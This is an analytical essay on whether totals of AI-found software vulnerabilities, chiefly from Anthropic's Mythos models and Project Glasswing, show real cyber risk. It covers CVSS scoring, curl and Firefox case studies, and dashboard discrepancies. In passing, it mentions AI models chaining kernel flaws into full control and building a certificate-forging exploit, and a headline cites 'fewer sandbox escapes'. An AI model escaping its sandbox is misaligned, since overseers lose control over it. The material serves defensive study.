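# Counting AI-Found Vulnerabilities versus Measuring Their Severity, Exploitability and Reach

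## From a software flaw to mass harm

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what the program's security rules should prevent, such as reading another customer's records or taking over the machine. Finding one used to be slow work for a few specialists. In 2026 AI systems began to find them by the thousand. Many people now read the totals as a measure of how dangerous AI has become in cyberattacks, though others think the totals show much less.

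The dispute became public on April 7, 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, but declined to release it to the public. Anthropic wanted safeguards that could block dangerous uses before making the model generally available. In the launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said the model was better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had already found thousands of serious ones, "including some in every major operating system and web browser".

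Some readers were alarmed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), writing in Fortune, described an "industrywide panic". In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, an economist's study of how the model affected the firms that got it, Mosk (2026) reports that Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of the largest banks about the model, and that the Governor of the Bank of England said it might "crack the whole cyber risk world open".

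Others wanted more evidence before they believed Anthropic's claims. Schneier and Lie (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, complained that the public had seen a "highlight reel", with no figure for how often the model flagged sound code as vulnerable. They took the decision to hold the model back as a sign of seriousness and did not accuse Anthropic of bad faith, but they argued that nobody outside could tell whether the examples were typical. The blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos* is much harsher. It points out that Anthropic's 244-page technical document on the model contains no count, list or severity breakdown of newly found vulnerabilities, so the claim of "thousands" rests on the launch posts alone.

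According to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic withheld the details because over 99% of the flaws still had no fix and attackers could have used the information. The company instead published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its write-ups, so that anyone can later check that it held them at the time. Outside contractors had by then reviewed 198 reports by hand and mostly agreed with the model's severity ratings. Anthropic extrapolated its claim about the remaining flaws from those reviews.

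Project Glasswing let organizations selected by Anthropic use the model for defense. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Participants were to search their own code and open-source code, and fix the flaws they found before similarly capable models spread. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update reported more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws by late May. Anthropic added about 150 organizations on June 2, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Mosk notes that companies controlled from China or Russia could not join, and independent researchers who look for flaws for reward money did not get the model either.

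The original restriction did not last long. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with filters that pass cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. Glasswing partners got the same underlying model without those filters, under the name Mythos 5. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. In November, Anthropic released another version, described in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026).

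### The life of one vulnerability

An invented example illustrates what vulnerability totals count. Companies run a program called Ferry on their own servers so that customers can send them large files, and anyone on the internet can connect to it. In 2015, a programmer writes a routine that reserves memory for a 256-character file name but does not check that the name fits. This is a bug, a mistake in the code, but it does no harm at first because an earlier step cuts every name to 200 characters. In 2019, a colleague tidies the upload code and removes that step. The bug is now a vulnerability, because a stranger can send an overlong name and write past the end of the reserved memory.

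Carlini and colleagues trace a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, to code from 2003. A rewrite in 2010 turned the flaw into a vulnerability, which human reviewers and automated tests missed for sixteen years.

In 2026 someone uses an AI model to look for vulnerabilities in Ferry's source code. The model follows the procedure that Carlini and colleagues describe. It reads the code, makes guesses about where it might fail, runs the program to test them, and writes up any that the test supports. The write-up is a finding, which is a report that a vulnerability may exist. This one includes a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw and so shows that it exists. The input is a file with a 300-character name that crashes Ferry every time.

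A crash is a nuisance, but it does not let anyone into the server. To get in, an attacker needs an exploit, a program or input that uses the vulnerability to the attacker's advantage. In this example, the exploit would be a file name whose surplus characters make the server run the attacker's commands. Turning a crash into control can be hard, and sometimes nobody manages it.

The finder reports the flaw to Ferry's maker, perhaps through a bug bounty program, which pays for valid reports. By custom, the finder then keeps the flaw private. Anthropic says this usually lasts 90 days from discovery, or about 45 days from the release of a patch if one comes sooner. Meanwhile, according to Mosk, an organization authorized to issue identifiers for the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list reserves a number once it accepts the report. It publishes the entry when the flaw becomes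 public, usually together with a fix. Large software makers often issue their own numbers. The US National Vulnerability Database adds a severity score.

Until the fix exists, Ferry's flaw is a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers or researchers know about but that has no available fix. Writers use the term in different ways, which has confused the argument about Mythos. When Anthropic wrote of thousands of zero-days, it meant flaws that the software's developers had not known about. Mosk uses the term only for flaws that attackers were already exploiting on the day of disclosure, so none of Anthropic's thousands might count under that definition.

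Once the entry is public, the flaw is an n-day, a publicly known vulnerability that usually has a fix but stays open wherever nobody has installed it. Some of Ferry's customers update that night. Others wait for the next maintenance window, and a few have forgotten that they run Ferry. The entry helps customers who read it, but it also shows attackers where to look. Mosk cites earlier research which found that attacks on a vulnerability could rise by several orders of magnitude after disclosure. Public records make it easy to find the date of a fix, but they do not show who installed it.

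Somebody may then write an exploit and run it against every Ferry server that still has the old version, but far more often nobody does. Mosk finds a recorded attack within two or three months for only about 1% of the vulnerabilities published since January 2024. In a worse case, an attacker may find the flaw first and use it for months before Ferry's maker hears of it.

### What counts as a catastrophe

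Catastrophic cyber risk is the chance that a single cyber event causes many deaths or losses in the billions of dollars. California's Senate Bill 53, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States, took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident (AGORA archive copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

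If 5,000 companies each lost $200,000 in property through the Ferry flaw, the damage would total exactly $1 billion, and one more victim would push it past the size threshold. A cyberattack on hospitals could cross the other threshold with far less property damage. The definition covers tangible and intangible property but does not mention lost revenue. It also leaves unclear whether 5,000 break-ins through one flaw count as a single incident.

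The rest of the definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of catastrophe. Its clause on cyberattacks covers only those in which the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A gang that directs an AI model through a break-in would arguably fall outside that clause, however much it stole. The definition's numbers are therefore more useful outside the law than the full legal test, because the harm to victims is the same whether a person or the model directed the attack.

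### The inference in seven premises

The argument below is a reconstruction of how one gets from "AI has found thousands of flaws" to "a catastrophe is now more likely". No single author defends it in exactly this form, but Anthropic comes fairly close when it warns that such capabilities will soon spread to people who will not use them safely, and that the consequences could be severe.

1. AI finds many more real vulnerabilities than people and older tools did.
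2. Many of these vulnerabilities are severe, meaning that they could do a lot of damage if exploited.
3. Many can be made into working exploits, reliable enough to use against real, defended targets.
4. Attackers will choose to use them.
5. Attackers will do so before defenders fix them.
6. The flawed software runs on enough systems that attackers can get at.
7. The resulting losses can reach catastrophic size.

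Conclusion: the more vulnerabilities AI finds, the more likely a catastrophe becomes.

The total number of vulnerabilities is direct evidence about only the first premise. The first five premises can be written as a multiplication. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI finds 10,000 real vulnerabilities. Half are severe, a fifth of those yield a working exploit, attackers take an interest in one in twenty of those, and in half of those cases they attack before the fix. That leaves 10,000 × 1/2 × 1/5 × 1/20 × 1/2 = 25 vulnerabilities that attackers use.

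If AI finds another 10,000 flaws and all the fractions hold, attackers use 50. If defenders fix the whole second batch in time, the last fraction for that batch is zero, and attackers still use 25 although the total has doubled. The number attackers use could even fall if the second batch includes flaws they would otherwise have found themselves. So the inference holds only if the later fractions stay roughly the same as the total grows, which is a large assumption when most of the people finding flaws are defenders. Carlini and colleagues themselves expect language models to favor defense in the long run, though they think the transition may be "tumultuous".

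The multiplication is too simple in some respects. It treats each flaw on its own, but attackers combine them, and flaws that look minor individually can matter together. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview chained several vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control. The sixth and seventh premises also concern size more than number. One flaw in a program that half the world's companies run may do more harm than hundreds in programs that hardly anyone uses, so a catastrophe does not require a large total.

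Vulnerabilities can also lead to harm without an attacker, when the patches meant to fix them break things. Within six days in November 2026, Microsoft had an outage, US flights were halted nationwide, several banks had disruptions, and a classified network at the National Security Agency failed. Nicole Perlroth, a former New York Times cybersecurity reporter, wrote that AI had tripled the pace of vulnerability discoveries from the previous year, and that pressure to patch faster made updates more likely to break things. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) quotes her thread and a news report, based on three anonymous sources, that bank executives and the agency had blamed attempts to fix weaknesses identified by AI models. *Tech outages are "gentle" compared to what could come* (Backus, 2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence,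 Jay Clayton, told Congress that the outages were separate and came from maintenance and technical changes, not from a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. If the anonymous sources are right, the rise in discoveries contributed to that month's disruption, and premises 3 to 5 played no part.

### Why people count, and why others object

Totals are worth following because they are quick to produce, often public, and comparable over time. A company can count its findings within days, while evidence of attacks may take months to surface. Anthropic (2026) keeps a running public dashboard for open-source software, which on November 2 listed 37,966 candidate findings, 6,009 of them confirmed by outside firms. The CVE list gives a publication date and the affected vendors for every entry, which allowed Mosk to compare firms with and without Mythos Preview month by month.

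Counting new flaws also has an advantage as a test of a model's skill. A model may do well on old test problems by remembering the solutions, but it cannot remember a flaw that nobody had found. Carlini and colleagues turned to counting new flaws partly for this reason. The count is therefore decent evidence of what the model can do, though what attackers will do with the model is a separate question.

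The main objection is that a total treats all flaws as equal. Carlini and colleagues judge that the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit. But for a flaw it found in wolfSSL, an encryption library that Anthropic says billions of devices use, the model built an exploit that would let an attacker forge security certificates and host a convincing fake of a bank's website. Anthropic treats the confirmed count on its dashboard as one proxy for impact, not as a measure of harm prevented. It considers the number of patches more reliable, though slower to arrive.

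A vulnerability count also depends on where people have looked and what they choose to publish. Schneier and Lie expect models like Mythos to do best on software that resembles their training data, such as browsers, the Linux kernel and popular open-source projects, and to do worst, without expert help, on industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banking software. They worry that an attacker who knows one of those fields well could supply the missing expertise. A short list of known flaws in a hospital device may mean that the device is secure, or that nobody who understands it has yet used a good model to examine it.

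## What a count of AI-found vulnerabilities counts

The first premise of the inference is that AI finds many more real vulnerabilities than people and older tools did. For Anthropic's models alone, there are at least three counts, which can all be right because they count different things. In October 2026, The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that Project Glasswing had uncovered at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. On November 2, Anthropic's dashboard for open-source software showed 37,966. A week later, the security firm VulnCheck, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), could trace only 442 CVEs to Anthropic.

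The largest count is the hardest to check. Anthropic based it on a survey of only some Glasswing partners, and outsiders cannot see how each partner verified the flaws it reported. Anthropic called the count a likely undercount and expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project, since flaws that Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products do not appear on the dashboard. The open-source figures are much smaller, but anyone can follow them from one stage to the next.

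### From candidate to patch

The dashboard starts with candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as distinct crashes or hypotheses about a vulnerability that Claude produces, before anyone checks them. Six outside security firms then try to reproduce each problem, decide whether it is a real bug and how severe it is, and write a report for the people who maintain the project's code. Anthropic also sends maintainers some findings without this check, sometimes at their request.

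The table gives the figures for November 2. The totals for reports and patches were the same on November 30, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 | 94.2% of reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 | 31.0% of confirmed |
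| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 | 8.5% of candidates |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71.5% of reports |
| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of reports |

Anthropic also counts 733 identifiers for these findings. Of these, 230 are CVEs and 503 are GitHub Security Advisories, notices that projects publish on the code-hosting site GitHub.

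There are 60 candidates for every patch. The number of vulnerabilities that Anthropic has found lies between the two counts, because the candidates include false alarms and the patches leave out real flaws that still await a fix. The firms did not review a random sample of candidates, because Anthropic gives priority to findings that look critical or high in severity. The 94.2% rate could be higher or lower among the other 31,590, so applying it to all the candidates, which would give almost 35,800 real vulnerabilities, is unreliable. Anthropic's definition of a confirmed finding is also generous, since it includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because attackers cannot normally reach the code.

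The outside firms had confirmed only 1,862 of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic reported. The rest, nearly two-thirds, went out without outside review, and the dashboard warns that these may contain false positives. The reported findings are therefore not a subset of the 6,009 confirmed ones. Some of the confirmed findings that went unreported were duplicates, but Anthropic says that many are real bugs still waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

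Much of the drop from stage to stage comes from this shortage of people. Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that by October it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. A second queue forms at the projects, where volunteers often do the fixing. Anthropic wrote in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down, and that a high- or critical-severity bug took two weeks on average to patch. Reports rose from the 1,596 that Anthropic listed on May 22 to 5,087 in November, so maintainers had not had long to deal with many of them. The dashboard can also miss a fix that a project ships without an advisory.

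Companies that scan their own code patch it faster than open-source maintainers do. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity bugs that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to businesses being able to change their own code at once, while open-source reports go through a disclosure process and then to volunteers. The comparison is loose because businesses also choose what to scan and which findings to fix. Still, it suggests that little can be inferred about the quality of the other reports from the low number of patches in November. Some may be excellent but still waiting to be handled, and others may describe flaws that nobody thinks are worth fixing.

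### One bug, three CVEs or none

Even at a single stage, the total depends on what counts as one vulnerability. Mozilla announced in April that Mythos Preview had identified 271 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that readers who checked the security advisories got a different count because Mozilla groups the bugs its own staff find into "rollup" CVEs. Firefox 150 had three of these, covering 154, 55 and 107 bugs.

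Those add up to 316 rather than 271 because Mozilla's staff also look for bugs with other AI models, by manual inspection, and by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks. Some other browser makers issue no CVEs for flaws they find themselves. The same 271 bugs could therefore add 271, three or zero to a total, depending on how they are counted.

Mozilla's breakdown for all of April is more useful, because it separates the bugs by how they were found. The company fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders reported 41 of them. Besides the 271, Mozilla itself found 111, roughly a third with Mythos Preview, a third with other AI models and a third with techniques such as fuzzing. AI therefore found about 345 of the bugs, and Mozilla's older methods found fewer than 40.

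This is some of the best evidence for the first premise, since it concerns one program and one organization judged all the bugs. But in April Mozilla applied a powerful new method to code with flaws up to 20 years old. Such a search can use up a stock of old bugs, so the April figure is a poor guide to what AI will find in Firefox in future months.

Identifiers can also outnumber findings. Anthropic's public lists include three findings in FreeRDP, a program for controlling a computer remotely, that together received four CVEs. The project also published three GitHub advisories, and Anthropic's list links each advisory to all three findings. Counting each identifier as a vulnerability would turn these three findings into seven, so the dashboard's 733 identifiers cannot be read as a count of 733 vulnerabilities.

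### How curl judged its reports

curl is a program and code library for transferring data, with an estimated thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes openly about the vulnerability reports it receives. After the Glasswing launch, Stenberg accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview, but the access never came, and someone who already had the model ran it on curl instead. The report arrived on May 6. As Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, recounts, it listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". curl's security team spent some hours on them and agreed with one, at low severity. Three described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentioned, and the team considered the other an ordinary bug.

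Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model had been "primarily marketing". This one scan is not enough to support that conclusion, as Stenberg partly concedes by adding that the model may be much better on other code. In the previous eight to ten months, curl's developers had already used AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI, which led to two to three hundred bug fixes and probably a dozen or more CVEs. Mythos Preview searched the code after these easier bugs had been fixed, so its low count partly reflects the earlier tools' success.

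The scan had not found all of curl's vulnerabilities either. AISLE and others kept looking, and the June release fixed 18 more, none above medium severity and one of them 25 years old. *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) reports that AISLE found six of the 18. Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) then announced 22 more fixes for October, including one for curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023, so the June fixes had not shown that only minor flaws remained. The maintainers brought the release forward by a few weeks because of the high-severity flaw.

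In November, Anthropic scanned curl again, this time through a free service for open-source projects that sign up for it. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) explains that these projects get the model's reports immediately, without human review. An automated email to curl's maintainers reported 45 vulnerabilities, 44 rated low in severity and one medium. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the maintainers initially judged five of these to be vulnerabilities, all low in severity, and 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three more reports did not describe bugs. The last was completely wrong, and its suggested patch would have introduced the flaw it described.

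Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. The 91% is close to the outside firms' 94.2%. Anthropic's confirmed findings include some bugs that maintainers would decline to fix, so its high rate and curl's low one may both be accurate. The rate depends heavily on how a project distinguishes vulnerabilities from other bugs, and curl changed its criteria in 2026. Its maintainers, overwhelmed by reports, began to treat the most far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs, including some that they would once have rated as low-severity vulnerabilities. The 11% also comes from a single, unusually well-searched project, so it is not a reliable estimate for all 37,966 candidates.

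### What else moves a total

People who maintain vulnerability databases have complained about such problems for a long time. Steve Christey worked at MITRE and Brian Martin at the Open Security Foundation, and each helped run one of the main databases. Christey and Martin (2013), in *Buying Into the Bias*, describe four kinds of bias in the statistics that others draw from them:

- Selection bias comes from what researchers choose to examine, and from which of their reports a database's staff ever see.
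- Publication bias comes from what researchers and databases decide to make public.
- Abstraction bias comes from how people divide flaws into entries. One database may give ten flaws a single identifier, and another may give them ten.
- Measurement bias comes from mistakes in checking a flaw or judging its severity.

A single researcher could change the counts. In August 2008, one researcher with a crude but effective way of finding a particular type of flaw caused a spike that stood out in ten years of data. A prolific researcher of industrial control systems had stopped publishing and was keeping new flaws private to give a business an advantage. Christey and Martin predicted that journalists would soon write about changes in the number of flaws in these systems without knowing the reason for them.

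AI strengthens the effect of selection because a model can search a chosen target very thoroughly. Three projects, wolfSSL, FreeRDP and LibreOffice, account for more than a third of the CVEs that Anthropic had listed publicly by November 2. This does not show that they are the least secure programs Anthropic scanned, because Anthropic may have searched them harder or their maintainers may have issued CVEs more quickly. OSS Scanner also selects its targets. It mainly accepts established projects that matter to many users and usually turns away new ones, so its totals will come from code that others have often searched already.

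The count also depends on the method used to find the flaws. Roughly two-thirds of the CVEs on Anthropic's public list are memory errors, like the flaw in the Ferry example. These errors suit an AI model because software can confirm them. In Mozilla's system, the model builds and runs a test case, and a tool called AddressSanitizer reports when the program misuses memory. No general tool reports when a program shows one customer another customer's records, because somebody has to decide what the program should have allowed. Models do find flaws of that kind, including one on Anthropic's list that let anyone become an administrator of the chat program Rocket.Chat.

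curl offers a contrast. It is written in C, a language in which memory errors come easily, yet Stenberg attributes only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities confirmed there in 2026 to mistakes that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented. The difference may have more to do with curl's long history of testing than with how Anthropic searches, so it does not show how many other kinds of flaw Anthropic missed. It does suggest that the mix of flaws on Anthropic's list is a poor guide to the mix in software generally.

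More money for scanning also raises totals. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed $35 million in credits to open-source security work in August. If maintainers spend the credits on scans, they will probably find more flaws even if the models do not improve.

Counts also depend on the rules for reporting and publishing flaws. curl's maintainers have considered dismissing all low-severity reports, but the CVE program has an appeals process, and Stenberg expects that somebody else would issue the CVEs if curl refused. The exhausted maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July. A chart of reports to curl would show a steep fall that month, though the code was no safer. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws from January 2027. If that replaces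 the usual 90 days, more of its findings will become public sooner, and a jump in published flaws early next year may result more from the new timetable than from a better model.

Deciding which vulnerabilities to credit to AI is no easier. Stenberg says that every one of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved AI to some extent. If any involvement counts, all of curl's recent vulnerabilities are AI-found, even those a person spotted and only asked a model to write up. But a Firefox rollup CVE does not separate the bugs that AI found from the rest, and a Glasswing partner may fix a flaw without mentioning AI at all. Even for Anthropic alone, the dashboard lists 230 CVEs, while VulnCheck found 442 by looking beyond Anthropic's records to CVE entries, GitHub advisories and Linux kernel changes that credited the company.

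### Why the ledger did not add up

Alongside the dashboard, Anthropic publishes a ledger with one entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. Each entry begins as a cryptographic fingerprint and gains details as disclosure proceeds. The ledger should let outsiders check Anthropic's totals, but for months it did not match them. In June, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck found only 27 fixed entries in the ledger, although Anthropic had announced 88 published advisories. By September the ledger had 202 fixed entries, while the dashboard showed 421 patched findings. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, also found 82 CVEs in the main ledger but 70 in the separate CVE list, and a similar mismatch for GitHub advisories, with figures of 49 and 77. Garrity suspected that Anthropic had used AI to compile the ledger and had not checked it properly.

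Anthropic's ledger has since grown from 2,736 entries in early September to 7,349 on November 2, and the site now has a glossary and a change log. Anthropic also explains there that it leaves some identifiers off the lists until the disclosure period ends and the issuing authority has published the record. That may account for some of the mismatches. But the ledger still had only 217 fixed entries in November, compared with 629 patched findings on the dashboard, and the glossary does not define "fixed".

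VulnCheck took the 217 at face value. It wrote that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September and "fixed just 15 more", and called the result a "staggering failure". But the dashboard's total for patched findings rose by 208 over roughly the same period, from 421 to 629. The 15 counts only the ledger entries that changed to "fixed", so it reflects Anthropic's bookkeeping more than the findings. Maintainers also have to write most of the fixes.

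VulnCheck also saw the number of duplicates in the ledger jump from two to more than 1,600. Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as an entry that describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The jump is therefore not evidence for VulnCheck's interpretation, which was that other people were finding the same flaws first while Anthropic's reports waited in a queue.

More than a fifth of the ledger's entries turned out to be repeats. When Anthropic stopped counting them and some findings it had withdrawn, its totals for reports and acknowledgments fell below those it had published in October. Anthropic does not say whether it also removed repeats from the 37,966 candidates. If repeats are as common among the candidates that have not yet reached the ledger, several thousand of those are repeats.

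VulnCheck had better grounds for questioning the confirmation rate. It asked how the rate could rise from 91.4% to 94.2% while Anthropic was withdrawing findings and marking duplicates. Marking duplicates does not lower the rate, because Anthropic counts them as true positives. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that on August 26 the dashboard showed 5,008 reviewed findings and 4,576 confirmed ones. By November, reviewed findings had risen by 1,368 and confirmed findings by 1,433. New reviews alone cannot add more confirmed findings than reviewed ones. Anthropic must have revised some earlier verdicts or changed which findings it includes, so the higher rate does not simply reflect better findings by the model.

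### Counting under fixed conditions

Some counts avoid most of these problems. CyberGym, an academic benchmark, tests how many of a fixed set of vulnerabilities a model can find. Anthropic says that language models found under 20% of them at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Nobody can raise that score by choosing an easier program or issuing more CVEs. It can still rise if testers give the model better tools or more computing time, or if the model learned about some of the vulnerabilities from its training data.

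A similar comparison with real software is harder. Anthropic notes that Mozilla found over ten times as many vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as it had in Firefox 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The browser and the people judging the bugs were much the same. But Mozilla attributes the sudden improvement in AI bug-finding to both more capable models and much better techniques for using them, so the tenfold increase is not due to the model alone.

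Isolating the model's effect on the count would require giving two models the same copy of a program, the same tools and the same budget. The program's maintainers would then judge the reports without knowing which model wrote them, and merge duplicates before counting. If one model found 60 vulnerabilities and the other 20, the first would be better at finding flaws in that program. The scans of curl were not such a test, because its developers fixed bugs between scans, so each new tool searched cleaner code.

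Two searches of the same copy can also give a rough estimate of how many vulnerabilities both missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. Suppose one search finds 60 vulnerabilities and another finds 50, with 30 in common. The first search found 30 of the second's 50, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the vulnerabilities in the program, there are 100 in total. The two searches together found 80, which leaves 20 that neither found.

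The estimate assumes that the searches are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Two AI models with similar training probably find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, so more than 20 flaws probably remain unfound. Even a rough estimate of that number would be useful, because the maintainers can fix only the 80 flaws they know about, while an attacker with a different method might find one of the others.

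## What severity scores measure

By May 2026, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software and had itself rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Anthropic's figure of more than ten thousand for its Glasswing partners includes only vulnerabilities with those two ratings. Such ratings are the main evidence for the second premise of the inference, that many of the vulnerabilities could do a lot of damage. The strength of that evidence depends on what a rating measures and who assigned it.

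### How CVSS turns answers into a number

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard way to rate severity, gives each vulnerability a score from 0 to 10. FIRST, the US nonprofit that owns the system, divides the scores into low (0.1 to 3.9), medium (4.0 to 6.9), high (7.0 to 8.9) and critical (9.0 to 10.0). To score a flaw, analysts answer eight questions about it, known as the base metrics, and a formula converts the answers into a base score. The table shows the questions and constants in version 3.1, from 2019.

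| Base metric | What the analyst decides | Constants |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Where the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical contact 0.2 |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker cannot control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
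| User interaction | Whether a victim has to do something, such as open a file | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the damage crosses a security boundary into another component | Changes the formula |
| Confidentiality | How much secret information the attacker can read | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Integrity | How much data the attacker can alter | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Availability | How far the attacker can shut the system down | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

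If the damage stays within one security boundary, the formula has three steps:

- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]
- Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction
- Base score = impact + exploitability, up to a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

A flaw with no impact scores zero. If the damage crosses a security boundary, the impact formula and the constants for privileges change slightly, and the sum of the impact and exploitability scores increases by 8%.

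In the base score, "exploitability" describes how easily an attacker can get at the flaw. A high value does not mean anyone has a working exploit. FIRST tells analysts to assume the attacker has already found the flaw and knows the target system well, so an exploit that took an expert months to write still counts as low complexity if it works every time. If AI cuts those months to an afternoon, the base score stays the same, although many more people could now carry out the attack.

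### Heartbleed's 7.5 and a 9.8

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library, that became public in April 2014. By sending a malformed message, a stranger could read pieces of a server's memory, which sometimes held its private keys. The attack worked over the network, with low complexity, and needed neither an account nor any action by a victim. The loss of confidentiality was high, but the attacker could not directly alter data or shut the server down. The score is therefore:

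- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56) × 1 × 1] = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89
- Base score = 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5

Heartbleed's score of 7.5 makes it a high-severity flaw but not a critical one. INCIBE's *CVE-2014-0160* (2014), from the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the same score.

If the attacker could also alter all the data and shut the server down, the exploitability part would stay at 3.89. The bracket in the impact formula would become 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.915, raising the impact to 5.87. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. This is the score for a flaw that lets a stranger take complete control of a server over the internet, as the exploit for the invented program Ferry would.

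Ferry would score only 7.5 if attackers could crash the server and keep it down but do nothing else. Only the loss of availability would be high, and the formula gives all three kinds of loss the same weight. Ferry would therefore tie with Heartbleed, even though Ferry's owner can restart the server, while a thief can keep using a key stolen through Heartbleed until somebody replaces it.

The scores also have no unit. To build the formula, FIRST's committee sorted real vulnerabilities into the four grades, then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the constants until the scores roughly matched those grades. The committee accepted deviations of up to half a point, so a flaw it had graded high could score as critical. A score of 10 does not mean twice the damage of a 5, and adding up the scores of thousands of AI-found flaws does not give a sensible measure of danger.

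A flaw's severity grade depends on the version of CVSS used. INCIBE lists Heartbleed as 7.5 (high) under version 3 but 5.0 (medium) under version 2. According to a note in *CVE-2014-0160 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, version 2 rates the effect on the machine that has the flaw. It also says that stolen keys and passwords could enable further attacks, whose impact would depend on what the system protects. A chart of high-severity flaws that spans several CVSS versions may therefore rise or fall because the scoring changed.

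### The metrics that published scores omit

FIRST intended the base score as a starting point. In version 3.1, analysts can lower it with temporal metrics, which cover whether exploit code exists, whether there is a fix and how credible the reports are. A company can then use environmental metrics to adapt the score to its own systems.

These adjustments can put the same flaw two grades apart at different organizations. A bank that a leak would badly hurt could set its confidentiality requirement to high, which raises Heartbleed from 7.5 to 9.3. A company whose affected server hosts only public web pages could set the requirement to low and get 5.7. The temporal metrics have a smaller effect. A 9.8 flaw with an official fix and no known exploit code scores 9.8 × 0.91 × 0.95, or 8.5 after rounding up, which still counts as high.

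Published scores usually leave all this out. The NVD provides only base metrics, which makes sense because its analysts cannot know what each company keeps on its servers. FIRST expects users to add the rest. But people who count high and critical flaws generally use the published scores, which describe a reasonable worst case and do not account for any particular company's defenses.

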